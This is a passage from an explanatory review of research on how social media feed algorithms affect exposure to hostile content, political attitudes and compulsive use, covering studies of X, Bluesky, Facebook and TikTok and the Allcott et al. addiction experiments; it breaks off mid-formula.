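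A language model then labelled the values that each post expressed. The researchers used these labels to estimate which values made a post more likely to reach the "For You" feed. They included only posts from accounts the user followed, so that they could study how the algorithm chose from a pool the user had already chosen. Posts about security, tradition and following rules were more likely to reach the feed, and posts about caring, dependability or nature were less likely.

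Finally, for each user they correlated the importance of the 19 values to that person with how strongly the algorithm amplified them. A correlation of +1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and −1 that they were reversed. For users in both parties, the posts available from followed accounts had a correlation of +0.30 with the users' values, so people followed accounts that broadly shared their outlook. The values the algorithm amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' values.

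| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| The same, in a replication | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the gap. People like and repost what they agree with, but they often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, yet in the code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. If a Democrat argues with conservative posts, the algorithm may therefore show them more conservative posts, which may lead to more arguments.

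This mechanism is the weakest part of the paper. The engagement data covered 961 labelled actions by 149 people, so a share of 6.8% would be only about 65 replies. The researchers call for larger, causal tests. They also report another possible cause, which is that the posts with the most likes, reposts and replies across X as a whole expressed values closer to those of Republicans. A model trained on everyone's behaviour could learn to favour those values even if Democrats never replied to conservatives.

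Press coverage went further than the paper. Engadget described it as finding that X prioritizes ragebait, and quoted an interview in which Epstein spoke of a loop of "outrage baiting". But the paper measures the values in posts, not anger or provocation, and a post praising tradition can be calm. The negative correlations are also modest, and close to zero for Republicans. Nikita Bier replied that X's boost for friends' posts had since cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, which can't be checked with data from 2024.

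Most videos people see on TikTok come from strangers, so followed accounts are less useful as a comparison. Auditors can instead compare what the app recommends to supporters of different parties. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* describes imbalances in how much material users received from their own side and from the other side.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

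None of these auditors controlled the algorithm they studied. Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026), researchers at Northwestern University and the University of Chicago, controlled theirs by building their own feeds on Bluesky, an open-source network that resembles Twitter and lets outsiders supply the ranking. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, they randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election.

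The engagement feed began with the posts that had drawn the most engagement on Bluesky over the past day and week. It then favoured those most similar to what the user had engaged with before. The chronological feed took recent posts from across the whole platform, so it was not limited to followed accounts as Twitter's was. The third feed, which the researchers call "diversified extremity", started from engagement but adjusted the scores of political and social posts using a weighted sum:

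adjustment = α × P(toxic) + β × P(constructive) + γ × (1 if the author is a super-poster, otherwise 0)

The two probabilities came from Perspective, a set of Google classifiers that estimate how human raters would describe a text. The ranking moved toxic posts and posts by super-posters down, and constructive posts up. A super-poster was anyone who posted more than five times in 24 hours, roughly the most active 1% of users on a given day. The count restarted each day, so the penalty would apply to someone who posted twenty times in an afternoon but not to someone who posted about politics daily for a year.

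A pilot version, which left out super-posters, gives an idea of how light the adjustment could be:

score = ln(likes) × [0.965 × P(toxic) + 1.02 × P(constructive)] / [P(toxic) + P(constructive)]

In one of the researchers' examples, an insult aimed at a journalist scores 0.823 for toxicity and 0.146 for constructiveness, and has a multiplier of 0.973. In another, an argument for universal basic income scores 0.015 for toxicity and 0.743 for constructiveness, and has a multiplier of 1.019. If the insult had 1,000 likes, the argument would need only about 730 to rank equally. In the pilot, toxic posts made up 4.3% of the most-liked posts, 2.8% of the adjusted feed and 2.9% of Bluesky overall. But the most-liked feed contained only about ten toxic posts and the adjusted feed about seven, so the full experiment was needed to show whether the idea worked.

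The new algorithm's formula penalizes toxicity directly. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) nevertheless says that the algorithm reduces the reach of over-amplified accounts without judging content, and that toxicity fell even though the algorithm wasn't designed to moderate it. Because of the penalty, some of the fall in toxic posts was built in, and the experiment can't show how much the limit on super-posters would have achieved alone.

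Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that the engagement feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more in the weeks after it. For political posts alone, Kellogg Insight gives a post-election increase of 57.3%. Both figures could be right if the increase was much larger for moral outrage than for political content.

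The diversified feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed, but it still over-represented emotional, moral and group-related posts compared with Bluesky as a whole. It also contained slightly fewer constructive posts than the engagement feed, although the diversified formula rewarded them. Brady and colleagues suggest that the classifiers caused this. The classifiers also labelled about one in ten "constructive" posts as moral outrage, typically because a reasoned argument included an indignant sentence, and the engagement feed amplified these posts along with other outrage.

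Most of the additional toxicity came from strangers. At its peak, 15.8% of the posts that reached feeds through platform-wide popularity were toxic, compared with 10.0% of those from the user's own network. The researchers planned an even mix of the two sources in the diversified feed, which might have made it less toxic even if the formula had no effect. However, posts from each source were less toxic in the diversified feed than in the engagement feed, so the mix can't explain the whole difference.

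People with the engagement feed thought that their own political side was more hostile to the other than it really was. They were also worse at judging how others felt about toxic posts, but the two university accounts differ on the direction of the mistake. In the Northwestern account, William Brady says that users underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts. According to Kellogg Insight, users thought others were less tolerant of such posts than they really were, perhaps because users saw so many people fighting back. The second version makes more sense, because the researchers had expected toxic feeds to make toxicity look normal, and both accounts describe the result as a surprise.

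After the election, users of the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. Users of the engagement feed also did not post, like or share significantly more. Brady takes this as a sign that platforms may not have to choose between healthier discussion and happy users, and says that the new feed did not bore people into leaving. But participants had agreed to log in twice a day and to engage at least three times a week, so the study could measure satisfaction but could hardly show whether people would otherwise have left. A company that depends on retention would want a test without those requirements.

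### Chronological feeds are not neutral

Findings on untrustworthy and abusive posts are often the opposite of those on anger. In Meta's 2020 election experiment, for example, Facebook users moved to a chronological feed saw more posts from untrustworthy sources, but fewer uncivil posts. As with the platforms' own holdouts, switching a user to a chronological feed turns off many quality filters along with the engagement predictions, so results like these don't prove that engagement ranking improves quality.

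An example with invented numbers shows how this can reverse the answer. Suppose 10 of every 100 posts from followed accounts come from untrustworthy sources, engagement ranking raises this to 15, and a quality filter halves it.

| Untrustworthy posts per 100 | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 10 | 5 |
| Ranked by engagement | 15 | 7.5 |

The usual experiment compares the platform's actual feed (bottom right) with the chronological feed (top left). It finds 7.5 untrustworthy posts against 10, so it would be true to say that the algorithm reduces them by a quarter. Yet within each column, ranking by engagement increases them by half. The experiment's comparison is the one needed for deciding whether to offer users a chronological option, because it describes the two feeds people would actually get, but deciding how much weight to put on engagement requires the comparison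 within columns.

The Bluesky experiment came closer to the second kind. Brady and colleagues removed spam, hate speech and pornography from the pool before building any of the feeds, so filtering differed much less between them. But the engagement feed drew on popular posts and the chronological feed drew on posts in general, so the 80% rise after the election combines the effect of starting from popular posts with the effect of personalizing the feed.

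Chronological order also favours accounts that post often. A site that publishes fifty poor articles a day will fill more of the feed than one that publishes two good ones. Ranking also influences what appears in a platform's chronological feed. As Milli and colleagues note, people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, and authors learn to write what it rewards. Both habits would make the chronological and ranked feeds more alike, so comparing them on a single day probably understates the effect of years of engagement ranking.

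The answer can also depend on whether researchers count the share of bad posts or their number. Jack Bandy and Tomo Lazovich, in *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter* (2023), studied insults and similar posts that did not quite break Twitter's rules. Such posts made up a slightly smaller share of what people saw in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. But people with the ranked feed looked at more posts, so they saw more abusive ones in total. If people with the chronological feed saw 38% fewer posts, as in Twitter's holdout, abusive posts would have to be 1.6 times as common in their feed as in the ranked one for both groups to see the same number.

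### How many people see the worst posts?

These audits all report averages, which reveal little about material that most people hardly ever see. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues reviewed the behavioural research in *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation* (2024) and concluded that the average user sees little false and inflammatory content. Most of it reaches a small fringe of people strongly motivated to seek it out. Budak and colleagues therefore reject the common belief that algorithms are largely responsible for exposure to such content. Research on YouTube supports their conclusion. Studies found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions or links from other sites, after many people had feared that YouTube's recommendations led ordinary viewers towards extremism.

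Grinberg and colleagues, in *Fake News on Twitter During the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election* (2019), followed about 16,000 American voters and found that 1% of them accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sources. An average can hide this concentration. Suppose 1,000 users see 1,000 false posts between them in a week, in the same proportions. Ten people see 80 each, and the other 990 each see about one every five weeks. If a new ranking increased everyone's exposure by 20%, the typical user would see about one more false post every six months, while each of the ten would see 16 more every week.

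Budak and colleagues want regulators and researchers to focus on the people with the heaviest exposure, among whom they think real-world harm is most likely, and to hold platforms accountable for making that exposure easier. They also warn that there is little evidence from countries outside the United States and Western Europe, and that the harm may be worse in those countries. The audits of Twitter, X and Bluesky described above don't fill that gap, because they all studied Americans.

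Their argument is stronger for fake news than for political hostility. Few people see many false articles, but the ranked feed showed the typical participant in the Twitter audit angrier political tweets, which they had not gone looking for. In the Bluesky experiment, according to Kellogg Insight, hardly anyone engaged with toxic or highly charged posts. A small group wrote and rewarded them, and ranking by platform-wide popularity then showed them to everyone else. Some people's preference for extreme material explains much of who reads it, but not why it also appears in other people's feeds.

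Neither kind of audit is well suited to studying the fringe. A sample of 806 people would contain about eight from the most exposed 1%, and fewer if those people are reluctant to install a researcher's browser extension.

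## Does a more inflammatory feed change what people think and feel?

Audits record which posts a ranking shows people, but not whether those posts change them. In the Twitter audit, people felt slightly worse about the other political side right after reading tweets from the ranked feed, but Milli and colleagues leave open whether this effect lasts.

Researchers look for more lasting effects by changing the feeds of randomly chosen people for a week or more, then surveying participants about politics. Three such experiments seem to have conflicting results.

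| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Political views | Affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | From ranked to chronological | 3 months | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm switched on or off | 7 weeks | More conservative when switched on, no change when switched off | No detectable change |
| X, 2024 | Hostile political posts moved up or down | 1 week | Not a main outcome | Shifted by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale |

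### Facebook and Instagram without ranking

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on Facebook and Instagram, run with their owner, Meta. In August 2020, Meta placed invitations at the top of American adults' feeds. The researchers randomly assigned those who agreed to take part to either their usual ranked feed or a chronological one. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, covering the presidential election and the dispute over its result.

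The chronological feed made people use the platforms less. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms in 2020 Election*, participants who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time each day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. Both groups were above average because the volunteers were heavy users to begin with, but the chronological group spent about a fifth less time than the ranked group. Some of that time went to competitors. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that participants moved to a chronological feed spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube.

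The content of people's feeds also changed. On Facebook, posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8% and political posts by 15.2%, while uncivil posts fell by 43%. Untrustworthy sources initially supplied only 2.6% of the average feed, and uncivil posts made up only 3.2%, so a person scrolling through 100 posts would have seen about two more posts from untrustworthy sources and one or two fewer uncivil posts.

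After three months, Guess and colleagues detected no change in affective polarization, how far apart people were on political issues, what they knew about politics, or whether they voted.

Other experiments in the same project also found no effect on attitudes. One removed reshared posts. Another, described in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), showed 23,377 Facebook users about a third less from friends, groups and pages that shared their politics. None of the eight attitudes it measured changed. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reported that cutting posts from untrustworthy sources by about 70% had no measurable effect, even on the people who had been seeing the most of them.

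### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

Meta was changing the ranked feed while Guess and colleagues were studying it. Around the election, the company made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that Guess and colleagues' 2023 paper had not reported these changes, so readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation. Using separate Facebook data, they estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election.

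By a rough calculation, the emergency changes might account for up to half of the difference between the feeds, but the ranked feed would still have had the smaller share of untrustworthy content without them. Guess and colleagues found that this share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological feed's share is set at 100, the ranked feed's is about 59. If the emergency changes had lowered the ranked figure by 24% for the whole experiment, it would have been about 78 without them. The correction should be smaller than this, because the emergency period covered only about the last seven of the experiment's thirteen weeks. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently, and Bagchi and colleagues warn that a surge in election rumours could have hidden part of the drop.

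It is harder to tell what the changes mean for the attitude results. The changes may have made the ranked feed less hostile as well as more accurate, in which case Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with an unusually mild ranked one. Outsiders can't check, because Meta has not published the timing and effects of most of the 63 changes. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later paper in the dispute, argues that this omission raises fundamental questions about the reliability of the data.

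The academics, rather than Meta, had the final say over what they published. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. The next two experiments did not need a platform's permission.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment run in the summer of 2023 on X, which let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. The researchers paid 4,965 American users a few dollars to stay on a randomly assigned feed for seven weeks. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed before the experiment and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could test the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

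Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on an index of policy priorities and opinions about current events. The difference was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move a typical person from the 50th to about the 55th percentile of conservatism. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. The algorithm did not change affective polarization or which party people identified with.

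Switching the algorithm off had almost no effect. The estimate on the same index was 0.02 standard deviations, and its published p-value implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06. If switching off undid the effect of switching on, the estimate would be about −0.12, far outside that interval. This part of the experiment had three times as many people as the part that switched the algorithm on, so a shortage of data can't explain the difference.

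The averages for the four groups show the asymmetry more directly.

| Outcome (%) | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithm | Algorithm throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Finds the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Does not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
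| Follows any conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

The people who stayed on the chronological feed differ from the other three groups, which look much alike. Seven weeks with the algorithm seem to have brought new users' views close to those of people who had used it all along.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithm changes whom people follow. It shows users posts by conservative activists they have never heard of, and some users follow them. Those users still see the activists' posts if they later switch to the chronological feed. For people the researchers had switched to the algorithm, the chronological feed would have contained a larger share of posts from conservative accounts than it did for people who had stayed on it. The share was 9 percentage points higher, an increase of 60%. People who switched the algorithm off did not change the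 kinds of accounts they followed.

This probably explains only part of the asymmetry. In the table, only about four in a hundred people followed a conservative account when they would otherwise have followed none. To produce the average shift of 0.12 alone, these people would each have had to move by about three standard deviations, which is implausible. Others may have added to the conservative accounts they already followed, but most of the effect probably came from reading the ranked feed. People may also keep an opinion after they stop seeing the posts that persuaded them.

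The asymmetry comes from comparing two sets of people, because nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. Users of the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and more likely to have a degree. Adjusting for these differences didn't change the results, but people who choose a chronological setting may also differ in ways that a survey doesn't measure. Many of them had probably used the ranked feed before, since it was X's default. If its effects were permanent, these users should already have shown them, unless the algorithm had changed since.

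### Moving only the hostile posts

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, left X's algorithm running but changed the position of hostile political posts. An earlier draft, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed as it loaded and sent it to the researchers' server. There, a language model picked out the political posts and checked each one for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working with the other side. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. The server then sent back a reordered feed, about three seconds later than usual. The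 control groups had the same delay but no reordering. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition to design better feeds, also used browser extensions.

The experiment took place during the 2024 presidential campaign, and 1,256 people finished it. Participants used their normal feed for three days and then the altered one for seven. For one group, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, and this group saw 91% fewer of them than a control group did. For another, it added about 11 hostile posts a day that came from other participants' feeds and matched the participant's politics. This raised exposure to hostile posts by 23%.

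On the day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings towards people in the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made them 2.1 degrees warmer and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder. Both effects are uncertain, with intervals of 0.2 to 4.1 and 0.2 to 4.8 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues found no sign that Democrats and Republicans reacted differently. They compare the size of each shift to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. They did not survey people again later, so the study can't show how long the shifts lasted.

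The extension also placed short surveys among the posts to measure people's emotions while they scrolled. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts were 5.1 points less angry and 3.7 points less sad. Those who saw more were 5.1 points angrier and 4.4 points sadder. Calm and excitement didn't change. In the final survey, people rated their emotions over the whole week, and none of these differences appeared. Hostile posts therefore seem to affect people's mood for a short time and their opinion of the other party for at least a day longer.

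### Why the results differ

The experiments contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. Guess and colleagues, in their Facebook study, and Gauthier and colleagues both took people off a ranking algorithm and found no change in their politics. The Facebook study has no counterpart to Gauthier and colleagues' 2023 result for switching the algorithm on, because everyone in it was already using ranked feeds when it began. It is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm never influenced anyone. Experiments in which people leave a platform fit this explanation fairly well, because leaving also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues point to a 2018 study in which deactivating Facebook reduced polarization. A 2020 study found that deactivating it lowered support for Trump, though the result missed the threshold its researchers had set in advance.

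Persistence can't explain everything, however. Most of Piccardi's participants had presumably also used X's algorithm for a long time, yet they felt warmer towards the other party after one week with fewer hostile posts. Some of a feed's effects on people's feelings are evidently reversible.

The size of the change in content is a more likely explanation. Hostile posts made up 10.6% of what Piccardi's participants saw at the start, so a 91% cut removed nearly ten posts in every hundred. Facebook's chronological feed removed between one and two uncivil posts in every hundred, but it also added political and untrustworthy posts, which may have had the opposite effect on people's feelings. The two studies used different classifiers, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large. A chronological feed also keeps every hostile post from accounts the user follows, while Piccardi's extension moved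 those down too.

Removing bad posts in general may not be enough to change what people think or feel. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues made a large, targeted cut to posts from untrustworthy sources and found no effect. Perhaps an insult to the other party affects feelings about that party more than a false story does. The platforms also differed, as about 13.5% of the average Facebook feed in the 2020 experiment was political, compared with about half on X in 2023. No one has tried Piccardi's method on a feed with as little politics as Facebook's, and the effect there could be much smaller.

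Too small a sample probably doesn't explain the null result for affective polarization on X in 2023. Based on the figures Gauthier and colleagues report, they would have detected a shift of about 0.04 standard deviations in their combined index of partisanship and affective polarization. If people's ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of around 20 degrees, which is a guess, a two-degree shift is 0.1 standard deviations. Party identity hardly ever changes, so including it in the index would have diluted such a shift, but probably not hidden it. It seems more likely that X's whole algorithm, compared with a chronological feed, changes the amount of partisan hostility much less than Piccardi's extension did.

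Low statistical power is a bigger concern for the positive results. The estimated effect of switching the algorithm on comes from about 1,200 people, and both of Piccardi's confidence intervals only just exclude zero. Statistically significant results from small samples tend to overstate the true effect, so repeat experiments may well find smaller effects.

### From one person's feed to a whole society

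All three experiments changed the feeds of a tiny share of users and left everyone else's alone. This matters because most trials measure what happens when one person quits for a few weeks, while critics of social media are worried about what happened when nearly everyone joined and stayed for years. Felton (2026) makes this point about teenagers' mental health in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, but it also applies to politics.

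A simple formula shows what a trial on individuals leaves out. Suppose that a person's hostility to the other party is

hostility = baseline + a × D + b × S

where D is 1 if this person has a ranked feed and 0 if not, and S is the share of the whole population with ranked feeds. The effect of one's own feed is a, and b is the effect of living among people who have ranked feeds. A small experiment changes D for some participants, but S is the same for all of them, so b cancels out when researchers compare the groups. The experiment measures a. Giving everyone a ranked feed would change hostility by a + b.

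In some cases, the indirect effect on other people is much larger than the direct effect on those who see something. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Facebook users in the United States could tell friends that they had voted and see how many others had done so. The feature produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it and 280,000 more among their friends, so counting only the direct effect would have missed more than 80% of the extra votes.

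Ranking could affect the political attitudes even of people with chronological feeds. Guess and colleagues acknowledged that these people still see posts their friends found through the algorithm and passed on. If politicians and publishers write angrier posts to suit the ranking, those posts also reach people with either kind of feed. Milli and colleagues note that the Facebook experiment could not capture this effect.

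Studies in which people stop using social media for a short time can also miss effects that built up over long use. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare these studies to asking long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, to stop for a week. The users would still speak the language, but that wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues reasonably expect these problems to make experiments underestimate the harm in most cases. But nobody knows how large b is for polarization, or even whether it is positive or negative, since people may react against hostility around them as well as imitate it. If null results from individuals are weak evidence about society, they can't support the claim that feeds have polarized it either. Felton makes the same distinction when he answers one objection to the case against social media without endorsing that case.

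Experiments on individuals are better suited to smaller decisions, such as whether one user should switch to a chronological feed. Guess and Gauthier tested that kind of change, where everyone else's feed stays the same. To study larger changes, researchers would have to randomize whole groups of connected people, such as schools, towns or online communities. Platforms have used this method for years to test new features. This method needs many more participants for the same precision, because each group counts roughly as one observation, and it would still miss the effects of politicians and publishers who write for the whole country.

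## What makes a feed hard to put down, and what loosens its hold?

Many users complain that they spend more time on feeds than they intended. Some scroll out of habit, rarely thinking about it. Others plan to stop and fail, or stay mainly because their friends are there. A tool that helps with one of these problems may do nothing for the others.

### Interface features and ranking features

Kentucky's attorney general is suing TikTok over its recommendations, infinite scrolling, autoplay and push notifications, alleging that the company designed them to exploit young people's vulnerabilities. A state court has let the case proceed, according to State AG Report's *TikTok Can’t Scroll Past Kentucky’s Lawsuit*. Critics of other platforms point to much the same features, and often to unpredictable rewards as well.

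| Feature | Why it might prolong use | Interface or ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite scroll: more posts load before the user reaches the end | Removes the stopping point at which people would decide whether to go on | Interface |
| Autoplay: the next video starts by itself | Continuing takes no effort, while stopping does | Interface |
| Notifications: a sound, badge or message | Remind people of the app when they are doing something else | Interface, though software may choose what to send and when |
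| Unpredictable rewards: an occasional very good post among duller ones | The next post might be the good one, as with a slot machine | Both |
| Personalised recommendation: posts chosen for this user | Makes the next post more tempting than whatever else the user could be doing | Ranking |

A platform can change its interface and its ranking separately. It could rank posts with the same value function but put a "next page" button after every twenty posts, or keep the endless scroll but show posts newest first. But their effects depend on each other, since few people would scroll for long through posts that bored them.

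Chronological feeds also mix good posts with dull ones, probably less predictably than ranked feeds do, because they aren't sorted to put the good ones first. The popular comparison to slot machines therefore doesn't explain why ranked feeds hold people longer.

A feature that lengthens visits may be addictive or merely engaging. In the policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) suggest telling the two apart by asking what users would choose in advance. A feature is addictive if users would rather not have it but use it when it is in front of them, and merely engaging if it makes them want to set aside more time for the app. Infinite scroll and autoplay seem more likely to be addictive, because they add nothing to the posts themselves. Personalised recommendation is harder to judge because it can make posts both more worthwhile and harder to resist. Allcott and his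 co-authors want more research on this distinction, which courts and legislators also need.

### Habit, self-control and addiction

In economics, a habit means that using an app today makes someone want to use it more tomorrow. A self-control problem means that people use it more than they would have chosen beforehand. Someone can have either without the other. A person who checks the news every morning may be happy with the habit, and a new user can stay up later than planned on the first night, before a habit has formed.

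Economists use "addiction" for the combination of the two. Clinicians require more, including continued use despite harm. The main American manual of mental disorders, the DSM-5, lists gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but has no diagnosis of social media addiction. Allcott and colleagues use the economic sense when they conclude that many people are addicted to social media.

Usage records alone can't show which of these is present. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that Kentucky's complaint describes a "habit moment" TikTok identified in its own data. Users reached it after watching 260 videos in their first week, which could take under 35 minutes at eight seconds each. But people who already like short videos will reach 260 sooner and are more likely to return, so the figure doesn't show that watching them created a habit.

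### Paying people to stop, and letting them limit themselves

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song used an experiment to separate habit from self-control problems. In spring 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. Participants installed an Android app, Phone Dashboard, that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, but not TikTok. The researchers then randomly assigned two treatments, independently of each other.

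The first treatment tested for habit. For three weeks, the researchers paid one group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. The group cut 56 minutes a day, or 39%, which shows only that people respond to money. But after the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. Without any habit, their use should have returned to normal immediately.

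The second treatment tested for self-control problems by letting people set a daily time limit for each app, starting the next day. When the time ran out, Phone Dashboard closed the app, and in most versions the user could not reopen it immediately. Although nobody received money for setting a limit, 78% of the group set limits that constrained them and kept them into the final weeks. This suggests self-control problems, because a person who always sticks to a plan has no use for such a tool. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, people in the group were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks.

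People seemed to understand their own behaviour fairly well, though they didn't always act on it. The control group underestimated its future use by only about six minutes a day, and people who knew that payments were coming correctly predicted that the effects would outlast the payments. Someone who took that into account would have started cutting down before the payments began, to make the paid weeks easier. Participants did cut down early, but only by about 12% as much as the researchers' model of a forward-looking person predicts.

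### Where the 31% comes from

The best-known result of the experiment is that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. Allcott and colleagues calculated this figure by combining the effect of the limits with the strength of habit, rather than measuring it directly.

In their model, past use builds up a "stock" of habit, and part of the stock fades in each three-week period:

next period's stock = ρ × (current stock + current use)

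Here ρ is the share that survives. The fading effect of the payments gives its value:

ρ = 12/19 − 19/56 ≈ 0.3

A second quantity, λ, is the extra use that each unit of stock produces. It has to be about 1.15 to explain the 19 minutes that remained in the first period after the payments.

Now suppose that temptation adds one minute a day to someone's use, permanently. The stock of habit from that minute eventually adds a further λρ/(1 − ρ), or about 0.49 minutes. Those extra minutes create more habit in turn, so the total is

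1 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 1.96 minutes

In the first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day. If the limits removed all temptation, the long-run effect of temptation is 24.3 × 1.96, or about 48 minutes a day. That is 31% of average use before the experiment, which was 153 minutes a day.

The model also gives estimates of daily use if habit, self-control problems or both disappeared.

| Predicted use, minutes a day | With self-control problems | Without them |
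|---|---|---|
| With habit | 153 | 105 |
| Without habit | 78 | 54 |

About half of the 48 minutes therefore comes from the habit calculation, and one result of the experiment doesn't fit that calculation well. If limits weaken habit, their effect should grow over time, but it shrank slightly over the twelve weeks. Allcott and colleagues note this and suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits, or that habit may respond differently to payments and to self-control tools. The 16% reduction is better supported than the 31%, which is a reasonable estimate of the long-run effect if the model is right.

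Some other assumptions probably make the estimate too low. For example, the limits may not have removed all temptation, and most of the alternative calculations in the paper give larger effects. But the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and Allcott and colleagues expect that simply offering the tool would have had a smaller effect. The experiment also took place early in the pandemic, before short videos spread to most platforms, and included only adults.

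Individuals differ widely from the average. In the 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes to daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Both treatments reduced behaviour that people associate with addiction, such as losing sleep because of their phones. The payments also improved an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. Neither treatment had a detectable effect on happiness, anxiety or depression.

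Allcott and colleagues put the cost of this overuse at about $20 billion a year across all American users. They also cite estimates that a single platform gives its users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year. So someone can use an app too much and still be much better off than without it. But these estimates of value usually assume that everyone else stays on the platform.

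### Users who would rather the app did not exist

Economists often value an app by asking how much money people would want to give it up. The answer depends on what their friends do. A student who wants a lot of money to leave Instagram may enjoy it, or may dread being the only one not on it.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tried to separate the two in experiments with college students, whose answers had real financial consequences. By the usual measure, TikTok and Instagram made the students better off. Once the researchers included the harm a popular app does to people who don't use it, both platforms made the students worse off. An earlier version of the paper (2023) reported that large shares of each platform's active users preferred that it not exist.

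An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A student values a world without the app at $0, being on the app with everyone else at −$10, and being the only person off it at −$60. The student would want at least $50 to leave while everyone else stays, and the usual measure would count that $50 as a benefit of the app. Yet the student would pay up to $10 to make the app disappear for everyone.

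This student may have no self-control problem, and a time limit wouldn't help. Being the only one to leave would make things worse, so people in this position need a way to leave together. A US campaign called Wait Until 8th applies this idea to smartphones. Parents promise not to give their child one before the end of eighth grade, at about age 14, but the promise takes effect only when ten families from the same grade and school have signed.

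The finding is less certain than the reasoning behind it. It covers two apps and one kind of user, and no participant had been a student after these apps had vanished. They may have imagined their friends meeting in person, when the friends might have moved to another app.

The trap and the self-control problem can also reinforce each other. If one person's overuse makes an app livelier and staying away lonelier, friends will use it more too and then form habits of their own. Allcott and colleagues' model doesn't include this effect.

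### Would more competition help?

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) shows why a rival with a better app may fail to win users over, even if people dislike addictive apps. In the paper's model, each platform first chooses how addictive to be. Users see these choices, decide which platforms to join, and divide their time between them. Platforms are free to use and earn more the longer people stay.

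Addictiveness has two effects in the model. It makes a platform worse to join, but it increases what a user gains from spending one more minute there. In the formula that Ichihashi and Kim use for illustration, the user's benefit from a platform is

1 − e^−(a − d) − 0.5a

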